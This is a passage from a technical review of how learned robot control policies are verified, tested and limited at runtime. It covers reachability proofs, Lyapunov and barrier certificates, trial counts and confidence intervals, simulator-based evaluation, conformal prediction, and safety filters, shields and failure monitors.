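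These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Their program needed to split only some of the units.

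### From one decision to a whole run

The aircraft proofs cover single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors add up. For example, an engineer might prove that a robot never chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, but the robot could still clip the obstacle while turning.

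To cover a whole run, the software calculates *reachable sets*. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states, X₀, and works out a set X₁ that is certain to contain every state the robot could be in one step later. It then does the same from X₁:

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\,g(x) : x \in X_t\,\}$$

If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden states, the requirement holds for the whole period. If one does overlap, the robot may be unsafe, or the set may include forbidden states that the robot can't reach.

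The calculated sets can grow quickly even when the robot is settling down. Suppose a robot is 0.9 to 1.1 m from a charging dock and its policy covers half the remaining distance each second. After one second it is 0.45 to 0.55 m away. Interval arithmetic subtracts a move of 0.45 to 0.55 m from a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 m as though the two were unrelated, and gets 0.35 to 0.65 m. This range is 1.5 times as wide as the starting range, when it should be half as wide. After ten seconds, the calculated range is 11.5 m wide, while the true one is 0.2 mm wide. Current programs reduce the problem by recording how each quantity depends on the starting state, as the straight lines did for the single network.

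### Proofs without a time limit

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps. To prove that a requirement holds for all future time, an engineer can look for a *certificate*, a function of the state that meets certain inequalities.

A *Lyapunov function* V works like a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the target state x* and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

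$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

If these conditions hold throughout a region that the robot cannot leave, it will approach the target from anywhere in that region. For the docking robot, let p be the distance to the dock and take V = p². Each step halves p, which reduces V to 0.25p², so κ is 0.75. This one inequality covers all future time, whereas within ten steps interval arithmetic could no longer locate the robot.

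The region itself also has to be proved safe to rely on. Li and colleagues define it as the part of a box B where V is below some level ρ. Their program then checks that, for every state x in the box,

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \bigl[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in B\,\bigr]$$

A robot that starts in the region stays in the box, and the value of V keeps falling, so the robot never leaves the region. The policy, the physics and V together form one calculation, which the program can bound in the same way it bounds a network.

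The method also allows for disturbances. Suppose something can shift the docking robot by up to 0.1 m every second. The next value of V is then at most 0.5V + 0.02. If V is 0.04 or less, the next value is also at most 0.04, so a robot that starts within 0.2 m of the dock stays within that distance forever.

A *barrier certificate* proves that the robot never enters a forbidden area, without showing that it reaches a target. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. In continuous time, the condition is that wherever h is zero or more,

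$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some α > 0. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer. If a robot must stay 0.3 m from a wall, h can be its distance from the wall minus 0.3 m. With α = 1 per second, the policy may drive at the wall at no more than 1 m/s from 1.3 m away and 0.1 m/s from 0.4 m away. The proof has to show that the trained policy obeys this in every state of the safe region. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a robot's actions during operation, which is a separate use.

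For a real robot, finding a suitable V or h by hand is often impractical, so researchers train another neural network to act as the certificate. They train it on sampled states, search for a state where the inequality fails, add that state to the training data and repeat. The trained certificate may still violate the inequality between the samples. Manganaris and colleagues add that the chosen type of network may be unable to represent a valid certificate. A verifier therefore has to check the finished certificate over the whole region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that using learned certificates shifts the work of verification but does not remove it.

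Training can make this final check easier. Li and colleagues use the verifier's bounds as a training signal, so that training favours networks with bounds tight enough to prove the inequality. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, the verifier checked the resulting model five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) took a reward-trained controller through all four steps and then ran it on a real machine, a small autonomous racing car that steers through hallways with 90-degree right turns. The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measured the distance to the walls in different directions, and the network turned these distances into a steering command ten times a second.

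The researchers described the car with standard equations for its position, heading and speed. Because the hallway had flat walls, they could also calculate the distance each laser would measure from the car's position and heading. They trained the controllers in this model with a reward of 10 for every step without a crash and −100 for a crash. A small penalty for steering, except in turns, encouraged smooth driving that would be easier to verify.

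The controller had to keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, wherever the car started within a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. In that time the car goes round the first corner and gets about halfway down the next hallway. The researchers trained twelve controllers that used 21 laser rays, three for each combination of two algorithms (DDPG and TD3) and two network sizes. They then applied Verisig, their tool for calculating reachable sets.

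Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve controllers. To keep the sets small, the researchers divided the starting range into 40 or 100 pieces, each of which took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. A full proof for seven seconds of driving needed roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time, though the pieces could run in parallel. Only about 10% of the time went on the network, and most of it went on the car and the laser scanner, because near a corner one ray might hit any of several walls and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

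With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. The tool could not complete the proof with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 the scanner can produce.

The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each 21-ray controller in each of two settings. In the first they covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the second they left the hallway as it was. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker condition than staying 0.3 m away.

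| Algorithm and units per layer | Controllers proved safe | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In the ordinary hallway, one of the two verified DDPG controllers had 0 safe runs out of 10 and the other had 2. A third, trained with the same settings, had 8, although Verisig could not verify it. The proofs were correct, but the model did not include the false readings that occur when a laser ray glances off a shiny surface and the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, they saw similar crashes. They tried and failed to train a controller that could handle the missing rays.

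When the surfaces were covered, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the other five in 45 of 50 (90%). These figures support a weaker conclusion than that of Ivanov and colleagues, who write that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. The model was evidently close to reality there, but the verified controllers were hardly safer than the others. In the ordinary hallway, safety depended much more on the training algorithm than on whether the controller had been verified.

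### What current tools can verify

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four programs in an annual competition attempted twelve verification problems, each with a neural network controlling a simulated system. The largest system any of them verified was a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables and a network of three 64-unit layers. The drone had to climb to a target height and stay there over a five-second run. Its starting position could be off by up to 0.4 m in any direction and its starting speed by up to 0.4 m/s along each axis, but its angles and rotation rates all started at exactly zero.

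The table gives the results of three of the programs on the drone and on two reward-trained systems. A time means that the program completed the proof.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Wheeled robot, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Wheeled robot, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
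| Docking spacecraft | 4 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The wheeled robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Its two controllers have networks of the same size, but the robust one learned from small sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the other. The training method can therefore matter as much to the proof as the size of the network.

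A proof can be hard even when the system has only a few state variables, as with the spacecraft. Its speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft, and it has to obey the limit for 40 seconds. Simulated runs appear to obey it, but CORA's reachable sets grow too large to be useful. JuliaReach completed a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

Frequent decisions also make a controller harder to verify. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts 50 times a second, as many walking policies do. CORA could verify it only with the range of each of the four starting values cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

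All the networks in the competition had fewer than about a thousand units and at most twelve inputs. By comparison, the laundry-folding robot's policy has several billion weights and takes in three camera images. The competition's problems were the same as in 2025, and the returning programs solved essentially the same ones as before, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

A logical proof can sometimes replace step-by-step calculation. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a highway never collides, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. Their model covers a single lane with cars ahead and behind.

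When a full proof isn't feasible, some programs give a probability instead. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that set an upper limit on the probability that the policy chooses an unsafe action within a region of inputs. These methods handle larger networks, but they allow for some unsafe inputs that a full proof would rule out.

### What a proof does not cover

The racing car's proof did not apply to an ordinary hallway because the walls were shiny. A mismatch can also arise between the written requirement and the simulator, in which case the proof describes a different environment from the one where the robot learns. Prebet and colleagues found that the specification and simulator supplied for the same case study were inconsistent. When they tried to repair the inconsistencies, they found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems in the simulator, which was also used to train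 the controller.

Cameras are harder to deal with than the laser scanner in a bare hallway. A formula gives the scanner's readings, but no usable formula gives the pixels for every possible child, in any clothes and any light. An engineer can write "every pixel stays within 1% of its value in this photograph" and may be able to prove something about that set of images, but the set doesn't include the same child in a different coat. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels also has 150,528 inputs, far more than anything in the competition. Manganaris and colleagues list more expressive specification languages as a research need, for describing abstract concepts that are hard to write formally.

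Memory makes the proof harder, because it must cover every possible history as well as every current reading. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that existing methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies, which carry an internal memory from step to step. One approach divides the possible memory contents into a finite number of cases, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the memory. Analysis of transformers, the type of network used in many recent robot policies, is also at an early stage.

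A proof, like a test result, applies to only one set of weights. Verisig gave different results for DDPG controllers trained with identical settings. After an update, the old Lyapunov function may still fit the new policy, which avoids having to train another, but the verifier has to check the inequality again. If each check takes days of processor time, a robot that updates its weights every hour will always be running an unverified policy.

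Engineers may be able to get around this when learning can only add a limited correction to a frozen policy, as in some methods for training on a physical robot. They can treat the correction as a disturbance of limited size, like the one that shifted the docking robot, and prove that the controller meets the requirement for every correction within the limit. The proof would then hold after any update to the added part. But the frozen policy has to be safe with the worst possible correction at every step, so the limit may have to be so small that the robot can't learn much.

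## Testing: how many trials, and which ones

No current verification program can handle a policy as large as the laundry robot's, so its engineers have to run the robot and count the failures. A trial on the real machine includes everything a mathematical model leaves out, such as shiny walls and worn gears. But each trial covers only one run from one starting position, and the engineers want to know about runs nobody has tried.

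### What a clean record supports

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

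$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, an engineer who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With no failures in 30 trials, the engineer can only say that it is below 10%. The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

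A failure during the test raises the limit, and with it the number of trials needed.

| Failures in n trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 |

The engineer has to choose the number of trials, n, before starting. If the engineer adds trials after each failure until the limit looks acceptable, that limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

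A result such as 9 successes in 10 needs a limit at each end. The lower limit is the success rate s at which a robot would manage nine or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would manage nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$10s^9(1-s) + s^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; s \approx 0.555, \qquad 1 - s^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; s \approx 0.997$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 55% to almost 100%. This result could come from a robot that fails nearly half the time or from one that hardly ever fails.

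For a robot that works continuously, testers can count hours instead of trials. If interruptions occur independently at a constant average rate, T hours without one support an upper limit of 3/T interruptions per hour. The 13-hour espresso run of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ could therefore show at most that interruptions occur less than about 0.23 times an hour, or once every 4.3 hours. This assumes that nothing interrupted the run and that the developers did not select it from several. A robot that stops every six hours on average has an 11% chance of completing 13 hours without stopping, but a 46% chance of doing so at least once in five tries.

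### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Some requirements are far stricter than 1%. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical testing cannot establish such rates for software. It also considers two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but the paper finds that this still requires too much testing.

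Another approach is to run separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. But two programmers may make the same mistake on the same hard case, and ruling this out by experiment would mean measuring failures just as rare as the original ones. Two policies trained in the same simulator could similarly share its errors.

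*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. Showing how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The lower figure follows from the rule of three. If human drivers have one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a car needs to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

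*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a safety engineers' mailing list, objects that nobody builds a car without taking precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence its engineers already had. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that a robot fails only once in a million trials, and give a 10% chance to a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in a thousand. A robot with the flaw would get through 3,000 trials without failing only 5% of the time, so that result would raise the engineer's confidence from 90% to 99.4%. An engineer who started at 50% would end at 95%.

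Support for "once in a million" still comes mostly from whatever justified the initial confidence, and the message acknowledges this. For written software, that justification might include a code review. Nobody can review a neural network in the same way, so the engineer of a learned robot has to rely more on proofs about parts of the system or on separate limits on its actions.

### How many trials robot papers run

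Published experiments use far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 report tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 don't give the number of trials. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 papers on vision-language-action policies and found that they usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gave confidence intervals.

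So few trials can establish large differences between policies but not moderate ones. Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide nearly a quarter of the time. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

The same calculation applies to results from earlier sections. PARTS raised success on the cable task from 10 to 19 out of 20. Chance would produce a gap that wide about 0.3% of the time, so the improvement is convincing. Training with Robometer led to 17 successes in 20, compared with 11 for RoboReward. Chance would produce that gap about 8% of the time, so this result is suggestive at best. HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials support a failure rate below about 3% on each task, but a rate near 3% may be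 too high for a factory that handles thousands of parts a day.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* and *RoboLab* (2026) both recommend about 100 trials to measure a single success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers can run fewer trials if they get more information from each one, for example by grading partial progress, since a robot that drops a shirt at the last fold has done better than one that never moved. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but only 18 with graded scores.

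Arkhangelskiy records how long each success takes. For an arm that moved objects between bins, comparing the full distributions of these times distinguished the policies in each of two pairs, with 25 to 30 runs per object. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in success rate would have taken 600 to 1,500 paired runs. Comparing distributions shows only that two policies differ, so a separate measure is needed to determine which is better. The best policy was about seven times slower than a person operating the same arm remotely.

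A *sequential test* lets researchers check results as they come in and stop early. It uses stricter thresholds to allow for repeated checks. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores.

Because results differ between training runs, more trials of one policy do not show how well the training method works. *RoboPSer* (2026), which trained a robot hand to spin pens, reports confidence intervals based on 10 to 50 trials but acknowledges that it trained only one policy per configuration, because each run took hours of supervised practice.

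### Choosing the conditions

The trials also have to represent the conditions of use. Suppose a robot always fails from 5% of its possible starting positions and never from the rest. If an engineer picks ten positions at random and runs the robot 30 times from each, there is a 60% chance that all 300 trials succeed. The trials are not independent, because repeating a position reveals almost nothing new. If the engineer picks 300 different positions at random instead, the chance of missing the problem is less than one in a million. Similarly, testing a claim about unfamiliar objects requires enough different objects, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends 93 for an estimate within 10 points.

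Fixed starting positions are more useful for comparing two policies, because a difficult position then counts against both. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the policies get different results in 30% of pairs.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) compared policies pre-trained on many tasks with policies trained on one task, all of them learning from demonstrations. The team controlled how trials started, varied the test conditions, and ran 50 real trials per policy, task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The pre-trained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when conditions differed from those in training. Testing only under ordinary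 conditions would have missed most of this advantage.

The team also kept the real trials *blind*, so the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. Someone who knows may place the object a little more conveniently for the policy they favour, or give it a few more seconds to finish.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, organised blind comparisons across seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random without telling the evaluator which they are. The evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs both policies from closely matched starts, scores their progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better. In its simplest form, the ranking gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

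$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A policy with a strength 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of their comparisons. The researchers prefer a version that also accounts for the task's difficulty.

The evaluators collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 runs in total. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from all these runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because both rankings came from the same tasks. The method shows which policies are better than others, but not whether any is good enough, and it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of one factor, such as the camera angle.

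### Looking for failures on purpose

If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs, random trials will take 10,000 runs on average to find a failure. *Falsification* searches for one instead. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula, runs a simulation and calculates the satisfaction margin, which measures how far the run was from violating the requirement. Software then changes the starting position, the floor or the timing of a push to reduce the margin, and repeats until the margin becomes negative or time runs out. The adversary that Shi and colleagues trained to make ANYmal fall was a search of this kind.

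Some searches use generated video instead of a physics simulation. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, which runs policies inside a video model under ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult conditions. A person then judges the outcomes.

As Manganaris and colleagues note, falsification gives a weaker guarantee than verification. A single failure shows that the robot does not always meet the requirement, but a search that finds none may have missed some. The failures a search finds are also a poor guide to how often the robot fails, because it selects difficult conditions.

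*Importance sampling* can estimate the rate of a rare failure by making difficult conditions more common and then correcting for the change. Each failure counts by the ratio of how often its condition x occurs in use, p(x), to how often it occurs in the test, q(x):

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a robot falls only on wet floors, one trip in 1,000 crosses a wet floor, and the robot falls on 20% of those trips. It falls on 0.02% of all trips, so ordinary testing would take 5,000 trips on average to produce one fall. Suppose an engineer instead wets the floor in half of 200 trials and sees 20 falls. The engineer weights each fall by the share of trips that cross a wet floor in normal use divided by the share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 20 × 0.002/200 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is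 the correct rate.

The estimate depends on how often the engineer assumes floors are wet. If they are actually wet on one trip in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method also misses failures in conditions the engineer never thought to include.

### Testing in simulators and world models

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but the results have to match what happens on the real robot. For a single policy, they can be badly wrong. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

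A learned world model can replace hand-written physics. In a full test, the policy receives an image and chooses an action, and the world model generates the next image. At the end, a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded, though a model used for this can misclassify the outcome. Researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and real success rates across several policies. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

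*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model called HF-WM on six RoboArena policies, with 90 sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983 between its predictions and the real results. *OSCAR* (2026) did a similar test with seven policies. One version of its model had a correlation of 0.867, but the correlation for the order of the policies was only 0.643. Both models received the sequence of actions for each session in advance, so these tests do not show what happens when a policy reacts to generated images and the errors build up.

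Other studies compare world models with a conventional simulator, which provides weaker evidence about reality. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six models across five policies.

World models also tend to be too optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its comparison models generated successful endings for failed grasps. Its own training method reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made real tasks look easier than they were, though each policy had only five real runs per task. A model that overrates every policy equally can still rank them correctly, but its success rates would mislead anyone deciding whether a robot is fit for use.

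An engineer can choose a poor policy using a simulator even when its results correlate highly with real ones. If some tasks are much easier than others, a simulator that reproduces only those differences in difficulty will correlate well with reality without showing which of two policies is better. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much success an engineer could lose by using a simulator to pick the best policy for each task. None of 51 correlations from eleven robot papers could guarantee a choice within 5 percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

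These are worst cases, and the actual losses varied. A world model with a correlation of 0.785 lost only 1.2 points, while a physics simulator with a correlation of 0.45 lost 41.5. Using the best single policy on every task would have lost 25.5 points, and the simulator did correctly identify that policy.

Viola finds the *mean maximum rank violation* more useful. For each policy, this measure takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these gaps. With K policies, choosing the simulator's top-ranked policy instead of the best one loses at most K times this average. HF-WM's value was 0.002, so choosing its top-ranked policy of the six would lose at most 1.2 percentage points by the measured success rates. But with 90 sessions per policy, those rates are uncertain by up to about 10 points.

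### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to correct a simulator's bias. Their method, SureSim, reproduces each of n real trials in simulation, then adds N simulated trials that have no real counterpart. With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one, the estimate in its simplest form is

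$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the robot scores 0.80 on average in 700 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it scores 0.74 in simulation and 0.62 in reality. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.12 in these pairs, so the corrected estimate of the robot's real-world average is 0.68.

Averaging the 60 real trials alone would also give an unbiased estimate. SureSim does better only if the differences Y − f between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. This correlation is across trials of one policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well may still fail the condition.

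The researchers tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, the paired correlation was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real testing. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and SureSim gave no benefit.

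The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers took the extra objects from a separate library and filtered out unsuitable items, so their experiment meets this assumption only approximately.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each prediction a margin of error based on the errors of past predictions. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands.

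Suppose software predicts how close a robot will come to a person during its next run. An engineer records 19 runs and finds that the predictions overstated the true distance by up to 12 cm. If the next run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest overstatement, so the chance that the next prediction is more than 12 cm too high is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore subtract 12 cm from the prediction. If the software predicts 50 cm, the engineer can say "at least 38 cm", and such statements will be true at least 95% of the time.

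With n recorded runs and an allowed error rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so a few extreme errors no longer determine the margin. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n and the method cannot give a margin at 95%.

The 95% is an average over runs and over possible sets of recorded data, so the software could be right on nearly every run in an empty corridor and wrong on half in a crowded one. At an error rate of 5%, a robot that makes 100 runs a day would come closer than the stated distance about five times a day.

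The guarantee weakens when the next run no longer resembles the recorded ones. Suppose the engineer retrains the policy to move faster, and every prediction error doubles. The 12 cm margin now covers only runs whose error would previously have been 6 cm or less. If 11 of the 19 recorded runs had errors that small, the statements are right a little more than half the time, although the software still reports 95%. Moving the robot to a busier building could have the same effect without any change to the policy's weights.

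The engineer can restore the guarantee by recording new runs with the new policy in the new building. If the robot updates its weights every night, the engineer would have to record new runs every morning before it starts work.

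## Limiting the robot while it runs

Engineers have to repeat a proof or a set of trials whenever the policy's weights change. They can avoid some of this work by checking each action before the robot takes it, instead of predicting what the policy will do. The policy proposes an action, and a much simpler component passes it on, changes it or replaces it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes such a component as a filter that takes the robot's current state and desired action and returns a safe action. The filter does not depend on the policy's weights, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the policy, as long as the robot and its sensors stay the same.

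### Shields

A *shield* blocks actions that would break a written rule. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), it intervenes if and only if the robot would otherwise be certain to break the rule eventually. The shield has to look ahead because a collision one step away may already be unavoidable.

Suppose a warehouse robot and a forklift each move one square at a time. Entering a dead-end aisle is not itself a collision, but the forklift can then follow the robot and trap it, and the robot may be unable to avoid a collision. To find such traps, software first marks every situation in which the two collide. It then marks every situation in which, whatever the robot does, the forklift's next move could lead to a marked situation, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation. Every unmarked situation has at least one permitted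 action, so the robot always has one available.

In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), learners with a shield did at least as well as those without one, and most learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The guarantee no longer holds if that model is wrong, for example if the forklift can actually move two squares at a time.

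The marking also needs a finite list of situations. With 100 squares, the robot and forklift have 10,000 combinations of positions. An arm with seven joints has about 10¹⁸ situations if the position and speed of every joint are each divided into 20 levels. For continuous movement, engineers therefore often use a formula instead.

### A filter in one dimension

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.3 m away. Let d be the distance between them in metres and v the robot's approach speed in m/s. A *control barrier function* filter enforces the same condition as a barrier certificate, but during operation and whatever the policy proposes. With h = d − 0.3 and a rate of 2 per second, the condition is

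$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -2h, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad v \le 2(d - 0.3)$$

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 |

At a distance of 0.8 m, the filter reduces a policy command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s but leaves a command of 0.6 m/s unchanged. A robot that always drives at the maximum speed the filter allows halves its remaining distance to the 0.3 m limit about every 0.35 seconds and never quite reaches it.

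When the robot can move in several directions, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one. At 0.8 m, if the proposed command is 1.5 m/s towards the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm, a reading of 0.8 m means the person is 0.7 m away, and the filter allows 1 m/s instead of the correct 0.8 m/s. The excess is 0.2 m/s at every distance, so it matters most close to the person. At a reading of 0.4 m, the person is 0.3 m away and the robot should have stopped, but the filter allows 0.2 m/s. The robot moves slowly forward until it is 0.2 m from the person.

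The engineer can allow for this by subtracting the largest expected error from the reading, which changes the limit to v ≤ 2(d − 0.4). A robot with an accurate sensor then stops 0.4 m away, and one whose sensor reads 10 cm too low stops 0.5 m away. The robot can no longer hand someone a cup from 0.35 m, although the original requirement allowed it. No margin helps if the sensor does not detect the person.

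### Switching to a backup controller

Another design pairs the policy with a trusted *backup controller*, such as a program that brakes. Before each action, software predicts what would happen if the robot carried out the action for one step and then switched to the backup. If the robot would stay within its limits until it stopped, it takes the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

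Suppose the robot updates its action ten times a second and can brake at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s, it covers 0.1 m during one step and 0.25 m while braking. The policy may therefore keep the robot moving at 1 m/s until it is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65 m from the person. At that distance, the barrier filter would already have slowed it to 0.7 m/s. On a wet floor that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the robot must start braking 0.9 m from the person.

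A better backup gives the policy more freedom. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* notes that hand-designed backups often make the permitted region too small. Its method enlarges the region by using several backups and training an additional one by reward. SLowRL uses a simpler switch, in which a recovery policy takes over when a walking robot tilts too far.

### Monitors that call for help

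Some failures, such as a shirt slowly slipping off a table, are hard to express as a formula. A *failure monitor* estimates whether the robot is likely to fail and, if so, stops it or calls a person. Wan and colleagues describe several. ThriftyDAgger calls a person when the situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, while keeping human interventions within a set limit. Sirius-Fleet uses world models to predict failures across a fleet of robots, and relaxes its alarm thresholds as the robots' policies improve.

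A monitor has to balance missed failures against false alarms. Suppose a robot would fail 20 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor detects 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of the successful attempts. The monitor calls a person 67 times, but only 18 of those calls are for failures, and it misses the other two failures.

The alarm also has to come early enough. A person who needs five seconds to take over cannot prevent a collision half a second away, so monitors are better suited to failures that develop slowly. Many monitors are themselves neural networks, and their alarms can become less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the robot is also more likely to fail.

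### A filter on a real humanoid

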